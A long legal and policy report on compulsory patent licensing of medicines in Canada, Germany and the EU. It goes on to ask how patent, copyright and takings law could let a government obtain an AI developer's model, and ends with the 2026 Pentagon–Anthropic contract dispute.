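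The Government of Canada's *Review of the Patent Act Amendment Act, 1992 (Bill C-91)* (1997) reports that from 1987 the prices of patented drugs rose by an average of 1.6 percent a year, while consumer prices rose by 3.1 percent. Before the board existed, drug prices had risen faster than inflation. Eastman was at the board when he wrote his 1994 article and had an obvious interest in the board's success, but he also cites a GAO study, which estimated that the board had made the prices of some existing drugs a third lower than they would otherwise have been. There was much less evidence on new drugs.

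The board could slow price increases but could not bring a second seller into the market. It estimated that the price adjustments it had obtained from companies saved consumers almost C$33 million in 1995. That is far less than the C$211 million in savings attributed to licences in 1983, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The board's figure covers only companies that changed a price after it objected, and leaves out those that set a lower price from the start to avoid an objection.

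### Abolition in 1993

In 1991 Arthur Dunkel, head of the WTO's predecessor, compiled a draft of what became TRIPS. Smith reports that people generally considered Canada's system incompatible with its Article 31, which requires an authority to consider each licence on its merits. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between Canada, Mexico and the United States copied that article almost word for word.

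The Canadian government endorsed the Dunkel draft in 1992 and introduced Bill C-91, which became law in February 1993. The act ended compulsory licences for medicines before TRIPS was final. Companies that had a licence before December 20, 1991, could keep it, subject to the seven- and ten-year waits. Companies that received one after that date lost it when the act took effect.

Both treaty texts still allowed an authority to grant licences case by case, so Canada could probably have kept a narrower system. But Parliament also exempted drug patents from the general rule that let the Commissioner license an invention if its owner was not working it commercially in Canada. Apart from a temporary emergency power in 2020, Canada did not return to broad licensing of medicines for its own market.

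A Canadian court had upheld the licences in 1985, so the courts had not forced the change. A drug company had challenged the licences on constitutional grounds, arguing in part that they removed property rights, which the constitution leaves to the provinces. The court held that the federal government's power over patents included the power to change the terms of the monopoly a patent gives.

Abolition clearly delayed generics, but its effect on prices is hard to measure. Lee, Mahl and colleagues say in *Multinational Pharmaceutical Companies Shortchange Canada in Research and Development Investments* that average drug prices rose by 296 percent between 1985 and 2000. That is hard to reconcile with the board's figures. The paper's source is a report on drug expenditure, so the number probably measures spending, which also grows when people take more medicines or switch to newer ones.

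### Did the companies keep their research promise?

In return for the 1987 law, the association of brand-name drug companies promised that its members would raise their research spending in Canada from less than 5 percent of sales in 1984 to 8 percent by 1991 and 10 percent by 1996. The association repeated the 10 percent target in a letter to the industry minister in June 1993, after Canada abolished the licences.

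The companies met the target early. They spent close to 10 percent of sales on research in 1991 and 12.5 percent in 1995, according to the Government of Canada. They also exceeded a separate promise of C$400 million in new investment by the end of 1996.

Lee and colleagues report that the share peaked at 12.9 percent in 1997, stayed above 10 percent until 2002 and had fallen to 3.9 percent by 2019. They estimate that the companies fell more than C$7 billion short between 2010 and 2020.

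The industry says these figures rely on an outdated definition of research. The price review board, which publishes them, counts only work that would have qualified for a tax credit under the 1987 rules. By that measure, the association's members spent C$652.6 million in 2019. The association prefers a broader international definition and quoted C$2.2 billion for the same year.

A better definition might well raise the total, but the C$2.2 billion figure is misleading because it was the top of a range for the whole Canadian drug industry, including generic companies and other firms outside the association. Statistics Canada's range for the association's members alone, using the broader definition, was C$0.9 billion to C$1.4 billion. If C$652.6 million was 3.9 percent of the members' sales, that range is roughly 5 to 8 percent of sales, still below 10 percent.

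A better defence is that the promise was conditional. In a published comment on the article by Lee and colleagues, Bill Dempster quotes the 1993 letter, which included the assumption that the business and regulatory environment would not "undergo substantial change". Since the mid-2000s, drug companies have given public drug plans billions of dollars in rebates. How far the rebates excuse the companies depends on what counts as a substantial change, which the passage Dempster quotes does not define.

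The rise in research after 1987 is not strong evidence that better patent protection caused it, because the companies had also made a public promise and the board was publishing their results every year. Spending later fell while patent protection stayed in place, which counts against that explanation. Lee and colleagues also found no link across rich countries between drug prices and local research spending, although such comparisons leave out many other differences between countries.

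The promise was never legally enforceable. When research spending fell, the government could publish the figures but could not impose a penalty, and its trade treaties kept it from bringing back the old licences.

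## Germany's 2016 raltegravir licence and European crisis licensing

Germany's best-known licence kept an existing seller in the market, whereas Canada's licences brought in new ones. In August 2016 the Federal Patent Court let the American company Merck keep selling its HIV drug Isentress, even though the Japanese company Shionogi held a patent covering the active ingredient, raltegravir. The German government bought nothing, no generic company was involved, and Merck did not have to lower its price.

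Compulsory patent licences are very rare in Germany. Bird & Bird's *German Federal Patent Court grants compulsory licence for HIV-Medicament* reports that the raltegravir licence was the first the court had granted in preliminary proceedings in its 55 years. It had granted only one other, for the arthritis drug Polyferon in 1991, and the Federal Court of Justice overturned that on appeal. Stierle remarks in *Neues von der patentrechtlichen Zwangslizenz* (2020) that a few years earlier an article on recent German case law about these licences would have had nothing to discuss.

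### Two conditions and a fast route

Section 24 of the German Patent Act sets two main conditions for a compulsory licence. The company that wants the licence must have tried "within a reasonable period of time" (in the translation published by KEI) to get the owner's permission on reasonable commercial terms, and failed, and the public interest must call for the licence. The company applies to the Patent Court without needing any ministry's agreement, and the court sets the royalty if it grants the licence.

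A full case can take years, so Section 85 lets the court give provisional permission. The company must file its main suit before or when it applies for this permission, make a credible case that it meets the conditions of Section 24, and show an urgent public need for immediate permission.

The court assumes that the patent is valid and that the product infringes it, and leaves disputes about either to other proceedings. This mattered a great deal in the raltegravir case, because Merck thought the patent was invalid.

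### A patent that arrived after the drug

Merck had sold raltegravir in Germany as Isentress since 2008. Shionogi applied for its European patent in 2002 but did not receive it until March 2012, when doctors were already prescribing the drug widely. Merck had developed the drug itself and had its own, later patent on it. From 2012 raltegravir brought in about $1.5 billion a year worldwide.

In June 2014 Shionogi wrote to Merck's Japanese subsidiary that Isentress fell under the Japanese version of Shionogi's patent and that it was willing to grant a licence. The companies then negotiated for more than a year over a worldwide deal. Shionogi first asked for 3 to 10 percent of sales, depending on the country, and later for 5 to 12.5 percent, including 7.5 percent in the European Union. It also wanted a lump sum for past sales.

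Merck offered a single payment to settle everything. The published judgments black out the amount, but UNCTAD's *MSD v Shionogi (2017), German Federal Court of Justice* (2020) gives it as $10 million. Shionogi estimated that Isentress would earn at least $21.6 billion over the life of the patent, so the offer was less than 0.05 percent of estimated sales.

Shionogi sued in Düsseldorf in August 2015 to stop the sale of Isentress in Germany. Merck's European subsidiaries asked the Patent Court for a compulsory licence in January 2016, and for provisional permission in June. The Patent Court ruled two weeks before the Düsseldorf court was due to hear the infringement case on September 13.

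### Whether Merck had really tried

Shionogi called Merck's proposal a "zero offer" and argued that Merck had never seriously wanted a licence. In *Isentress* (2016), its first judgment in the case, the Patent Court (BPatG) looked at the talks mainly from Merck's side, asking what a sensible company in its position would have been willing to pay. Merck believed the European Patent Office would cancel the patent, so it could reasonably offer only what avoiding a lawsuit was worth to it.

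The judges saw that a company could abuse this approach by inventing doubts about a patent and refusing to raise a very low offer. They thought the risk of losing the case would deter most companies from trying. They also found Merck's doubts plausible. Merck had raised them throughout the talks, and the US patent office had repeatedly rejected a parallel application by Shionogi.

In *Raltegravir* (2017), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) agreed, but held that Merck's conduct was only just sufficient, given the special facts. Shionogi's offer would have required Merck to drop its challenge to the patent, and neither side had proposed a licence that let the challenge continue. By then an English court had also found the patent invalid, which supported Merck's position.

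The appeal judges ruled that a company cannot demand a compulsory licence only on condition that the royalty stays below a figure it has chosen. Merck had announced that it would ask for a cap, but told the court it would still take the licence if the royalty was higher than the cap.

This is a generous reading of the first condition. Merck met the condition even though it made an offer that its opponent was almost certain to refuse and did not improve it for the rest of the talks. Merck probably would have failed if the patent had been strong.

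### Which patients were at risk

The second condition was harder to meet, because doctors could choose from more than 30 approved HIV products. Raltegravir is an integrase inhibitor, which stops the virus from inserting its genes into human cells. Two other integrase inhibitors were on sale, including dolutegravir, which came from a joint venture part-owned by Shionogi. Shionogi argued that dolutegravir was the better drug.

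Under German case law, a court may not grant a licence if an essentially equivalent medicine is available. The Patent Court appointed a medical expert and accepted that many patients could do without raltegravir. But it found several groups that needed it:

- **Infants and children under 12.** Raltegravir was the only integrase inhibitor approved for babies from four weeks old. The main alternative for the youngest could damage the liver. The virus multiplies quickly in small children, which leaves little time to try another drug.
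- **Pregnant women.** Raltegravir lowers the amount of virus in the blood quickly, and so reduces the risk of infecting the child. This is especially useful when a woman learns of her infection late in pregnancy.
- **People who may just have been infected,** such as a nurse pricked by a used needle. Raltegravir was the only drug of its kind that German guidelines recommended for them.
- **Patients already taking it.** Any change of treatment could cause new side effects or fail. In a Dutch study, 16 percent of patients on dolutegravir had to stop because of side effects.
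- **Long-term patients with resistant virus.** Some had survived only because raltegravir became available after other drugs had failed, and they had few options left.

Both courts rejected Shionogi's argument that a handful of hard cases were private misfortunes and not a public interest. The BGH held that a relatively small group can be enough to establish a public interest, particularly if losing the medicine would put its members in great danger. The Patent Court added that treating one person also protects others, because it makes that person less likely to pass on the virus.

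Shionogi then asked for a licence limited to the patients who could not do without the drug. The judges refused because nobody could identify all of those patients in advance, since a doctor can't know who will react badly to a new drug until they have taken it. With a limited licence, Merck and Shionogi would have had to argue over individual prescriptions in court, and doctors might have avoided raltegravir for fear of being sued.

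The licence covered only the four forms of Isentress already on sale in Germany, and only for treating HIV. The Patent Court refused to include future versions, such as a 1,200 mg dose still awaiting approval.

The appeal judges relied heavily on the fact that patients were already using the drug. They stressed that these patients wanted to keep a treatment that had worked for years, rather than try a new one whose benefits were uncertain. A company that hoped to launch a new product under someone else's patent could not use this argument, however good its product was.

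### Whether the case was urgent

Shionogi also objected that Merck had known about the Düsseldorf hearing for almost nine months before it asked for provisional permission. In an ordinary German case, such a delay can defeat the request because it suggests that the company does not need urgent help.

The Patent Court held that this rule does not apply under Section 85, because the urgency belongs to the public. It gave the example of a deadly bird flu that had begun to spread among people, and said a court could hardly refuse to allow a life-saving drug because the manufacturer had applied a few weeks late. The BGH was a little more cautious, saying that judges can take delay into account but that delay alone does not show there is no public interest.

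By the time of the appeal, a ban on Isentress was no longer imminent, because in October 2016 the Düsseldorf court had put the infringement case on hold until the European Patent Office decided whether the patent was valid. The appeal judges still found the licence urgent, because without it Merck would have risked serious penalties by continuing to sell the drug. That is a good reason to protect Merck, but weaker evidence that patients urgently needed the licence.

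The licence's effect is therefore uncertain. If the Patent Court had not granted it, the Düsseldorf court might have banned Isentress in September 2016, or it might have put the case on hold anyway. The Patent Court later said that nobody could know what the Düsseldorf court would have done.

### Four percent of sales for a patent that fell

The Patent Court left the royalty to be decided in the main case and made Merck provide €6.5 million in security in the meantime. On October 11, 2017, before the court had set the royalty, an appeal board of the European Patent Office revoked the patent. Mondaq's *German Federal Court of Justice confirms the compulsory license* notes that this removed the basis for the licence, which the Federal Court of Justice had upheld three months earlier.

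Merck then argued that it owed nothing because, in law, a revoked patent is treated as if it had never existed. The Patent Court disagreed in its second judgment, *Isentress II* (BPatG, 2017). It held that Merck had to pay for the 13 months in which the licence had protected it from a sales ban.

Shionogi wanted a royalty of at least 8 percent of German sales. Merck proposed a fixed sum or, failing that, no more than 1.1 percent. The court tried to work out what two reasonable companies would have agreed on. It considered the usual royalties for medicines, which fell between 2 and 10 percent and occasionally reached 15, and then weighed the facts of the case.

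| Consideration | Effect on the royalty |
|---|---|
| Merck had no similar drug to sell instead, and patients who switched might never come back | Starting point of 10 to 15 percent |
| The patent's claims covered raltegravir, but its text contained only a fragment of what a chemist would need to arrive at it | Large reduction |
| Merck also needed its own patent to make the drug | Further reduction |
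| The licence was not exclusive | The usual reduction |
| Shionogi had to help a competitor and lost the chance to sell more of its own drugs | Moderate increase |
| Merck could go on attacking the patent | Small increase |

The court set the royalty at 4 percent of Merck's net sales of Isentress in Germany. The judges did not give a number for each step in reaching that rate, and said that an exact calculation was impossible. They put the patent's share in the development of raltegravir at about a tenth, but only as an illustration.

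The German court's 4 percent rate happens to match Canada's before 1993, but Canada's was a flat rate on the generic's lower price. The German court chose its rate for one weak patent, and Merck paid it on the full price of a brand-name drug. A patent that described the drug properly would probably have earned a much higher royalty, since the largest reduction would not have applied.

The licence was also unusually easy to put into effect. Merck already had factories, regulatory approval and the necessary know-how. It needed only protection from a lawsuit, so it could use the licence the next day.

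### Why Sanofi failed with alirocumab

Two years later the French company Sanofi also sought a compulsory licence. As in the raltegravir case, the company wanted to keep selling its own established drug. This was Praluent, an injection that lowers cholesterol with an antibody called alirocumab. Sanofi's American competitor Amgen, which sold a similar drug called Repatha, held a patent that covered the antibody and had sued Sanofi in Düsseldorf.

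Taylor Wessing's *No compulsory licence for Sanofi's Praluent in Germany* (2019) reports that the Patent Court refused Sanofi provisional permission in September 2018 and that the Federal Court of Justice upheld the refusal on June 4, 2019. Sanofi had met neither condition, according to Comparative Patent Remedies (2020), a legal blog.

Sanofi first asked for a licence on June 20, 2018, nearly two years after Amgen had sued, and offered a royalty of 2 percent of its German sales. Amgen replied on July 3 that it could not answer during the US holiday week but would do so soon. Sanofi went to court nine days later. In *Praluent* (2018), the BPatG considered three weeks far too short for a negotiation between competitors already litigating over the patent.

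Sanofi argued that waiting would have been pointless because Amgen never licensed competitors. But Amgen eventually replied, on July 24, that it would consider a licence in exceptional circumstances if Sanofi let it see the trial data that supposedly showed Praluent was better. Sanofi did not reply before the hearing in September. When it wrote again in November, it did not address the request for data or improve its offer.

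In *Alirocumab* (2019), the BGH explained why the data mattered. A patent owner that sells its own drug has little reason to license an equivalent one, but good reason to license a better one, because a court may otherwise force it to. A company that seriously wants a licence should therefore help the owner check its claims about its drug, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

The size of the offer was not decisive, since Sanofi offered a percentage of sales and Merck had offered a tiny lump sum. But Merck had talked to the patent owner for more than a year and explained its doubts about the patent, while Sanofi had sent one letter before suing.

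Sanofi's public interest argument relied on a large trial in which 334 patients on Praluent died, about 15 percent fewer than the 392 who died in an equally large placebo group. The Patent Court doubted the result, partly because the fall in deaths from heart disease alone was not statistically significant.

The court then assumed that the result was right, and still refused the licence. The trial compared Praluent with a placebo, so it could not show that Praluent was better than Repatha. Repatha's own placebo trial had not shown a fall in deaths, but its patients had suffered a serious heart problem 3.3 years earlier on average, compared with 2.6 months in the Praluent trial, so they were already less likely to die.

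European regulators had approved Repatha for every use they had approved Praluent for. Some patients had done badly on one drug and well on the other, but the court found no evidence that the drug itself was the reason. The burden was on Sanofi to prove that Praluent offered something Repatha did not, rather than on Amgen to prove that the two were equal.

This standard is demanding because companies rarely run trials against a competitor's drug. But under the BGH's ruling, a court can find a public interest if a sound clinical trial shows a benefit, such as fewer deaths, that nobody has demonstrated to the same extent for the alternatives. The applicant can also prove the advantage in some other way. Raltegravir met the standard without a direct comparison because it was the only approved or recommended option of its kind for some patients.

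The refusal immediately affected the infringement suit, in which the Düsseldorf court ruled for Amgen in July 2019 (Richter, 2019, *Amgen prevails against Sanofi in licence dispute*).

### The emergency powers of 2020

Section 24 works only if a company is willing to sue for a licence. The BGH contrasted this with Section 13 of the same act, under which the German government itself can order the use of an invention for the public welfare or national security. The patent has no effect against such use, but the owner can claim reasonable payment from the federal state. The government does not have to negotiate first. This makes Section 13 closer than Section 24 to Section 1498 in the United States.

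In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the German parliament made Section 13 quicker to use. An amendment to the law on infectious diseases let the health ministry order the use of a patented invention, or tell a lower authority to do so, without a decision by the whole cabinet. It covered medicines and their ingredients, diagnostic tests, medical devices, protective equipment and disinfectants. The power depended on a formal finding by parliament of an epidemic of national importance, which parliament made in March 2020 and let lapse in November 2021. The ordinary power in Section 13 has no such time limit and is not confined to medicine.

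Canada passed an emergency power in the same week. If the health minister applied, the Commissioner of Patents had to authorize the government, or a company named by the minister, to make, use and sell a patented invention to the extent the emergency required. The minister needed a statement from the chief public health officer that there was a public health emergency of national concern. The Commissioner then set an adequate payment for the patent owner. An authorization could last at most one year.

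The Commissioner's power to grant new authorizations ended on September 30, 2020, before Canada approved its first COVID-19 vaccine that December. Neither Germany nor Canada is known to have used its emergency power, so there is no evidence on how quickly either power would have produced extra supplies or what patent owners would have received.

### The European Union's crisis licence

A national licence applies only in the country that grants it, which is awkward in a single market. Suppose a French factory makes the ingredient for a medicine that a German company finishes and sells in ten countries. The companies could need a licence in each country where a patent blocks them, each with its own procedure and royalty.

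Regulation (EU) 2025/2645, which the EU's legislators adopted in December 2025, lets the European Commission grant a single licence for the whole Union. It appears to have applied since January 2026. The Commission can grant a licence only after the EU has declared a crisis or emergency under one of the laws that the regulation lists, such as the EU's rules on public health emergencies, so a high price alone is not enough. The licence is a last resort for when voluntary agreements have not secured the supply, and the patent owner receives payment.

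The legislators' May 2025 compromise excludes semiconductors, natural gas and defence products, so the Commission can't use this licence to relieve a chip shortage.

They also decided not to make patent owners hand over trade secrets. Merck would not have needed them, because it had been making raltegravir for years. But a newcomer trying to make a complex vaccine would still lack the know-how, as manufacturers in poorer countries did during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the crisis could end before it learned how.

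## Which parts of an AI system these powers could reach

A closed AI model is even harder to copy under a patent licence than a complex vaccine. A generic drug company can work from a published compound, but a company with a licence under every patent that a leading AI developer owns still couldn't run the developer's closed model without its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers of closed models keep the weights secret and sell customers only the ability to send in questions and get back answers.

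The table applies the powers to a leading American developer's assets. Canada's old law covered only food and medicine, so the fourth column is for a hypothetical country that has extended a similar law to software.

| Asset | Section 1498 | March-in | Canadian- or German-style licence | What the state or licensee would hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Yes, for government use | Only subject inventions | Yes | Permission to use a published method |
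| Copyright in code | Yes, under subsection (b) | No | No | Protection from an injunction, but no copy of the code |
| Model weights | Probably not | No | No | Nothing |
| Training data | Only any copyright in it | No | No | Freedom to copy works it can already obtain |
| Unpublished methods | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Computing hardware | Chip patents and rights in chip layouts | Only subject inventions | Chip patents, within the narrow limits of TRIPS | Permission to have chips made, but no chips |
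| Staff | No | No | No | Nothing |

### Patents, including those from federal research

Overriding a patent could still help a company that has its own model. If a competitor sued a defence contractor for training its model with a patented method, the contractor could rely on Section 1498 for its government work. A German court could let a company keep supplying a model that hospitals already depended on, much as one let Merck keep selling raltegravir. In both cases the licence would protect the company from a lawsuit, and the company would supply the technology itself.

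Patents probably cover only a small part of what makes a leading model good. Musser (2026) points out in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that an inventor must define an invention specifically and cannot patent an abstract idea, such as a description of a new algorithm. Musser, a law student and former AI policy researcher, attributes most progress to better data, management, technical know-how and heavy spending on computing. Companies can protect the first three as trade secrets.

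March-in covers even less, because it applies only to federally funded inventions. GAO counted 13,720 computer-technology patents applied for between 2000 and 2024 that disclose federal funding, about a tenth of all patents that do. GAO lists computer technology among the fields where march-in has the most potential.

GAO did not examine whether AI developers use any of these inventions, and nobody appears to have published a count of the ones they use. The category includes far more than AI, and most of the patents applied for before late 2006 have expired. Some of the rest may well cover techniques that leading developers use, since federal agencies have long paid for university research on machine learning. But Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most leading language models, in 2017. GAO also cites an estimate that only half of firms that do research patent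 their innovations, and that some avoid patenting their most important ones.

Even if an agency found an important federally funded patent, march-in would achieve little. A developer with a popular model is clearly using the invention, so the agency would probably need another ground, such as a health or safety need. The government already has a free licence for its own work. A competitor with a march-in licence could use the published method but would have to train its own model.

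### Copyright in software

Congress added the copyright rule in Section 1498(b) in 1960. Before then, copyright owners seemed unable to recover anything from the government because it was immune from suit, according to a history by the copyright lawyer William Patry that KEI reproduces. The rule leaves the owner only a claim for compensation, and it clearly applies to the code that programmers write to train and run a model.

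Two recent cases suggest that the compensation could be low. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. US* (Federal Circuit, 2025), the Navy had installed a 3-D graphics program on more than 429,000 computers. It had agreed to limit how many people used the program at once, but its tracking tool did not work. The company wanted $200 a copy, or $85.9 million. The trial court awarded $154,400, based mainly on how much the Navy had used the program. The Federal Circuit upheld the award, describing the government as taking "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license" and focusing, as in *Leesona*, on the owner's loss.

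The Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. US* (2026) concerned software for combining military health records. The Defense Department had bought licences for 64 processor cores at $10,447 each, and its contractor then made copies covering another 290,334 cores. At the same price, the extra cores would have cost about $3 billion. The contractor made most of the copies while developing and testing the system. The trial court instead worked out what price the two sides would have agreed on for such copies, and awarded $12.7 million in total.

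The Federal Circuit approved that method but sent the case back because the trial judge had held the project's later cancellation against the company, although nobody could have foreseen it when the copying began. The company has asked the full court to rehear the case, so the amount could still change (Lyskawa, 2026, *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award*).

In both cases the government already had the software because the company had delivered it. Section 1498(b) limits what an owner can do about copying, but an agency that has never received a developer's code cannot use the statute to get it.

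Copyright may not protect the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that they probably lack a human author, because an automated process creates them, and that they are functional in any case. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) notes that the US Copyright Act does not define "model weights". The position in Europe is also unclear. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* treats the program that runs a model as ordinary software, but describes the legal status of the weights as puzzling.

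If copyright does not cover the weights, Section 1498(b) does not either. An agency that copied them could not use the statute to block an injunction, and the developer could not use it to claim compensation. Both sides would have to argue about trade secrets instead.

Authors and publishers might have claims too. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the Copyright Act does not settle whether a model's weights count as a copy of the works used to train it. They might if someone can reliably reproduce a work from them. An agency that copied such a model could owe both the authors and the developer money, though Section 1498(b) would prevent the authors from stopping the copying.

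### When taking a trade secret requires payment

The leading case on government use of trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data before they could sell a pesticide. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. The law let the EPA use one company's data to assess a competitor's product and publish some of the data. Monsanto argued that this was a taking without compensation.

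The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution's rule on takings. Their value comes from the owner's exclusive access, so the owner loses the property if the government publishes the secret or lets others use it. But whether there was a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- **Before October 22, 1972,** the law made no specific promise of secrecy, so later use or disclosure was not a taking.
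- **From then until September 30, 1978,** the law promised to keep trade secrets confidential. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- **After that,** the law told companies how the EPA might use or disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway had accepted those terms.

The same reasoning would help a developer that gave an agency its model weights for safety tests under a promise of secrecy. If the agency passed the weights to a competitor, the developer would have a strong claim. The claim would be weaker if Congress had required the developer to accept possible disclosure in exchange for permission to sell the model. Musser notes that scholars disagree about whether the government can attach such a condition.

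Seizing the weights from a company's servers would be a much clearer taking. The company would not have submitted them voluntarily, so the government could not say that the company had accepted the terms.

In *Monsanto*, the Court said that an owner cannot get an injunction against a taking "duly authorized by law" if it can sue for compensation afterwards. The decision does not itself authorize any taking. The EPA was acting under a statute, and an agency that wanted to seize a company's weights would also need a statute authorizing it to do so. Neither Section 1498 nor the Bayh-Dole Act gives that authority. Without such a statute, the company could ask a court to stop the seizure.

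Trade secrets may have stronger constitutional protection than patents. Musser cites a 2006 Federal Circuit decision that owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents, and a 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises". The 2006 decision, *Zoltek*, is weak support because the Federal Circuit vacated it six years later. Musser also notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. That exception might cover action to stop an immediate danger from a model, but it would be much harder to apply to a model the government simply wanted to use.

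### What compensation for a model might mean

In *Monsanto*, the Court described fair compensation as the loss in the secret's market value. For a model, that loss would depend mostly on what the government did with the weights. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, made a similar point about Monsanto's data. If the EPA used the data only internally, the company might lose ground in the United States but would keep its advantage abroad, while publication would destroy its advantage in both places.

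Suppose a developer spent $2 billion training a model and expects it to earn $5 billion in profit. An agency copies the weights to run the model for its own staff. The agency would otherwise have paid $300 million for access, which would have cost the developer $100 million to provide, so the developer loses $200 million in profit. The assumed losses in the other two rows are much larger because competitors get the model.

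| What the government does | Developer's remaining profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model for its own staff and keeps the weights secret | $4.8 billion | $200 million |
| Gives the weights to one competitor | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Publishes the weights | $500 million | $4.5 billion |

The $2 billion training cost does not affect any of these losses. A court might use it as evidence of value if nobody could estimate the model's future profits, which is likely when a model is new. But it would be a poor measure, because models that cost more to train are not always more successful.

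Compensation could depend heavily on the valuation date, because a model can lose much of its value when a better one comes out. If courts followed the approach in the 4DD case, the government could not reduce what it owed on the grounds that a competitor later made a breakthrough nobody had expected when the government took the weights.

A law that authorizes a seizure should also specify how the owner will be paid. Musser contrasts the pesticide law, which sent disputes over payment to arbitration first, with a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose the ingredients in their products. A federal appeals court struck down the Massachusetts law, which provided no way to compensate the companies.

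### Training data, chips and staff

A developer's training data usually combines public web pages, copyrighted books and articles, and material the developer created or bought. Section 1498(b) would let the government copy the copyrighted works, with compensation to their owners, but would not give it the developer's selection of data or unpublished methods for cleaning that data.

The data can partly substitute for the weights. Law360's *How Govt AI Protections May Affect Contractors Data Rights* points out that an agency with a contractor's dataset could train its own model to do a similar job. This would be realistic for a narrow task, such as handling benefit claims. To train a leading general model, the agency would also need the developer's methods and enormous computing power.

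An agency with ordinary access could also train a smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, though this would not give it the larger model itself. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid distillation, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* casts doubt on whether copyright covers a model's answers, so a developer might have only a contract claim.

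Section 1498 would let a contractor make patented chips for the government, but the contractor would need a suitable factory and the secret know-how to run it. A government in a hurry would do better to buy or rent computers. It would need legal authority to seize a developer's machines and would normally have to pay for them, as with other physical property.

None of these powers can make engineers work for the government. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) warns that people who joined a company to develop AI may not want to work on defence projects. Its example is a letter in which Google employees asked the company to cancel Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. If engineers resigned after a seizure, the government could probably still run the existing model for a while, but would struggle to build the next one.

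### Running a closed model on government computers

Suppose a US intelligence agency wants to run a company's best closed model in its own data centre, cut off from the internet, and the company refuses.

1. **Patents.** The agency hires a contractor and consents to its use of any US patent. The developer can no longer use its patents to stop the work.
2. **Software.** The contractor needs a program that can load the weights and run the model. It can write one or adapt existing software. If the agency already has the developer's code, Section 1498(b) lets the contractor copy it with the government's consent.
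3. **Weights.** The agency has no copy, and neither its contractor nor the published patents can supply one. It has to persuade the developer to sell, or find a law that lets it demand the weights.
4. **Operation.** If it gets the weights, the agency still needs enough suitable chips, and engineers who can make the model work on them.

If the model is open-weight, the agency would complete the third step by downloading it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that open-weight models still need separate software and often come with their own contract terms. The developer might sue for breach of those terms, but the agency would already have a working model.

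The best time for an agency to get a closed model's weights is before it depends on the model, while the developer still wants the contract. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that new federal purchasing standards require irrevocable rights for the government to use the AI it buys. Those rights help if a company later tries to withdraw permission. But a right to use a model on the company's servers doesn't include a right to receive the weights, so the agency would also need a clause requiring the company to deliver them.

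### Whether existing powers are enough

Some writers think the US government already has most of the power it needs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) surveyed laws that agencies could use to oversee the most advanced models. It called some "shovel-ready", while others would need new regulations but no new legislation. *Soft Nationalization*, a forum post about likely American policy, predicts that the government can meet its security needs in nearly all scenarios by combining such powers, and that it would nationalize a developer only as a last resort.

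A government can exert some control over an AI system without a patent licence or the model's weights. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). A government that wants to restrict sales, see test results or influence a company's decisions can do much of this with ordinary regulation and its power as a customer.

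Possession is harder for the government to obtain. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing industry, might help, but according to an analysis in Lawfare, its use against an AI company would depend entirely on what the government demanded.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026), written by a former engineer at a leading developer, assumes that a sufficiently determined government would change the law. That is plausible in a serious crisis. But this assumption implies that current law may not be enough, and even a new law could not make the staff cooperate.

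The government could also try to take the company instead of the model. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that it acquire half the stock of the major AI developers through what he called a one-time tax. This could give the government influence over the weights, data, computers and future research together, which no patent licence can do. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the plan would be an unconstitutional taking because shareholders would receive nothing. It argues that government pressure on companies to give up stakes is less obviously unconstitutional. Congress could answer the main legal objection to the Sanders plan by paying shareholders the market price, but that would be extremely expensive.

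## Government pressure on AI companies compared with the patent precedents

No government appears to have used a patent power to obtain an AI model. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude without the company's restrictions. It threatened to order Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts. Anthropic refused the department's terms, and the department applied the label. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes.

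### Two restrictions in a contract

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

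Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once it had supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it could not read the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The Pentagon therefore already had a working model on its own systems, which no patent licence can provide. It lacked permission for the two uses, and it depended on Anthropic for newer versions.

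In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to attack targets on its own and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends that position, arguing that commanders cannot plan around a vendor that reserves control over how they use a critical system.

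Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials said they could invoke the Defense Production Act to use the software even if the company objected. Amodei refused on February 26.

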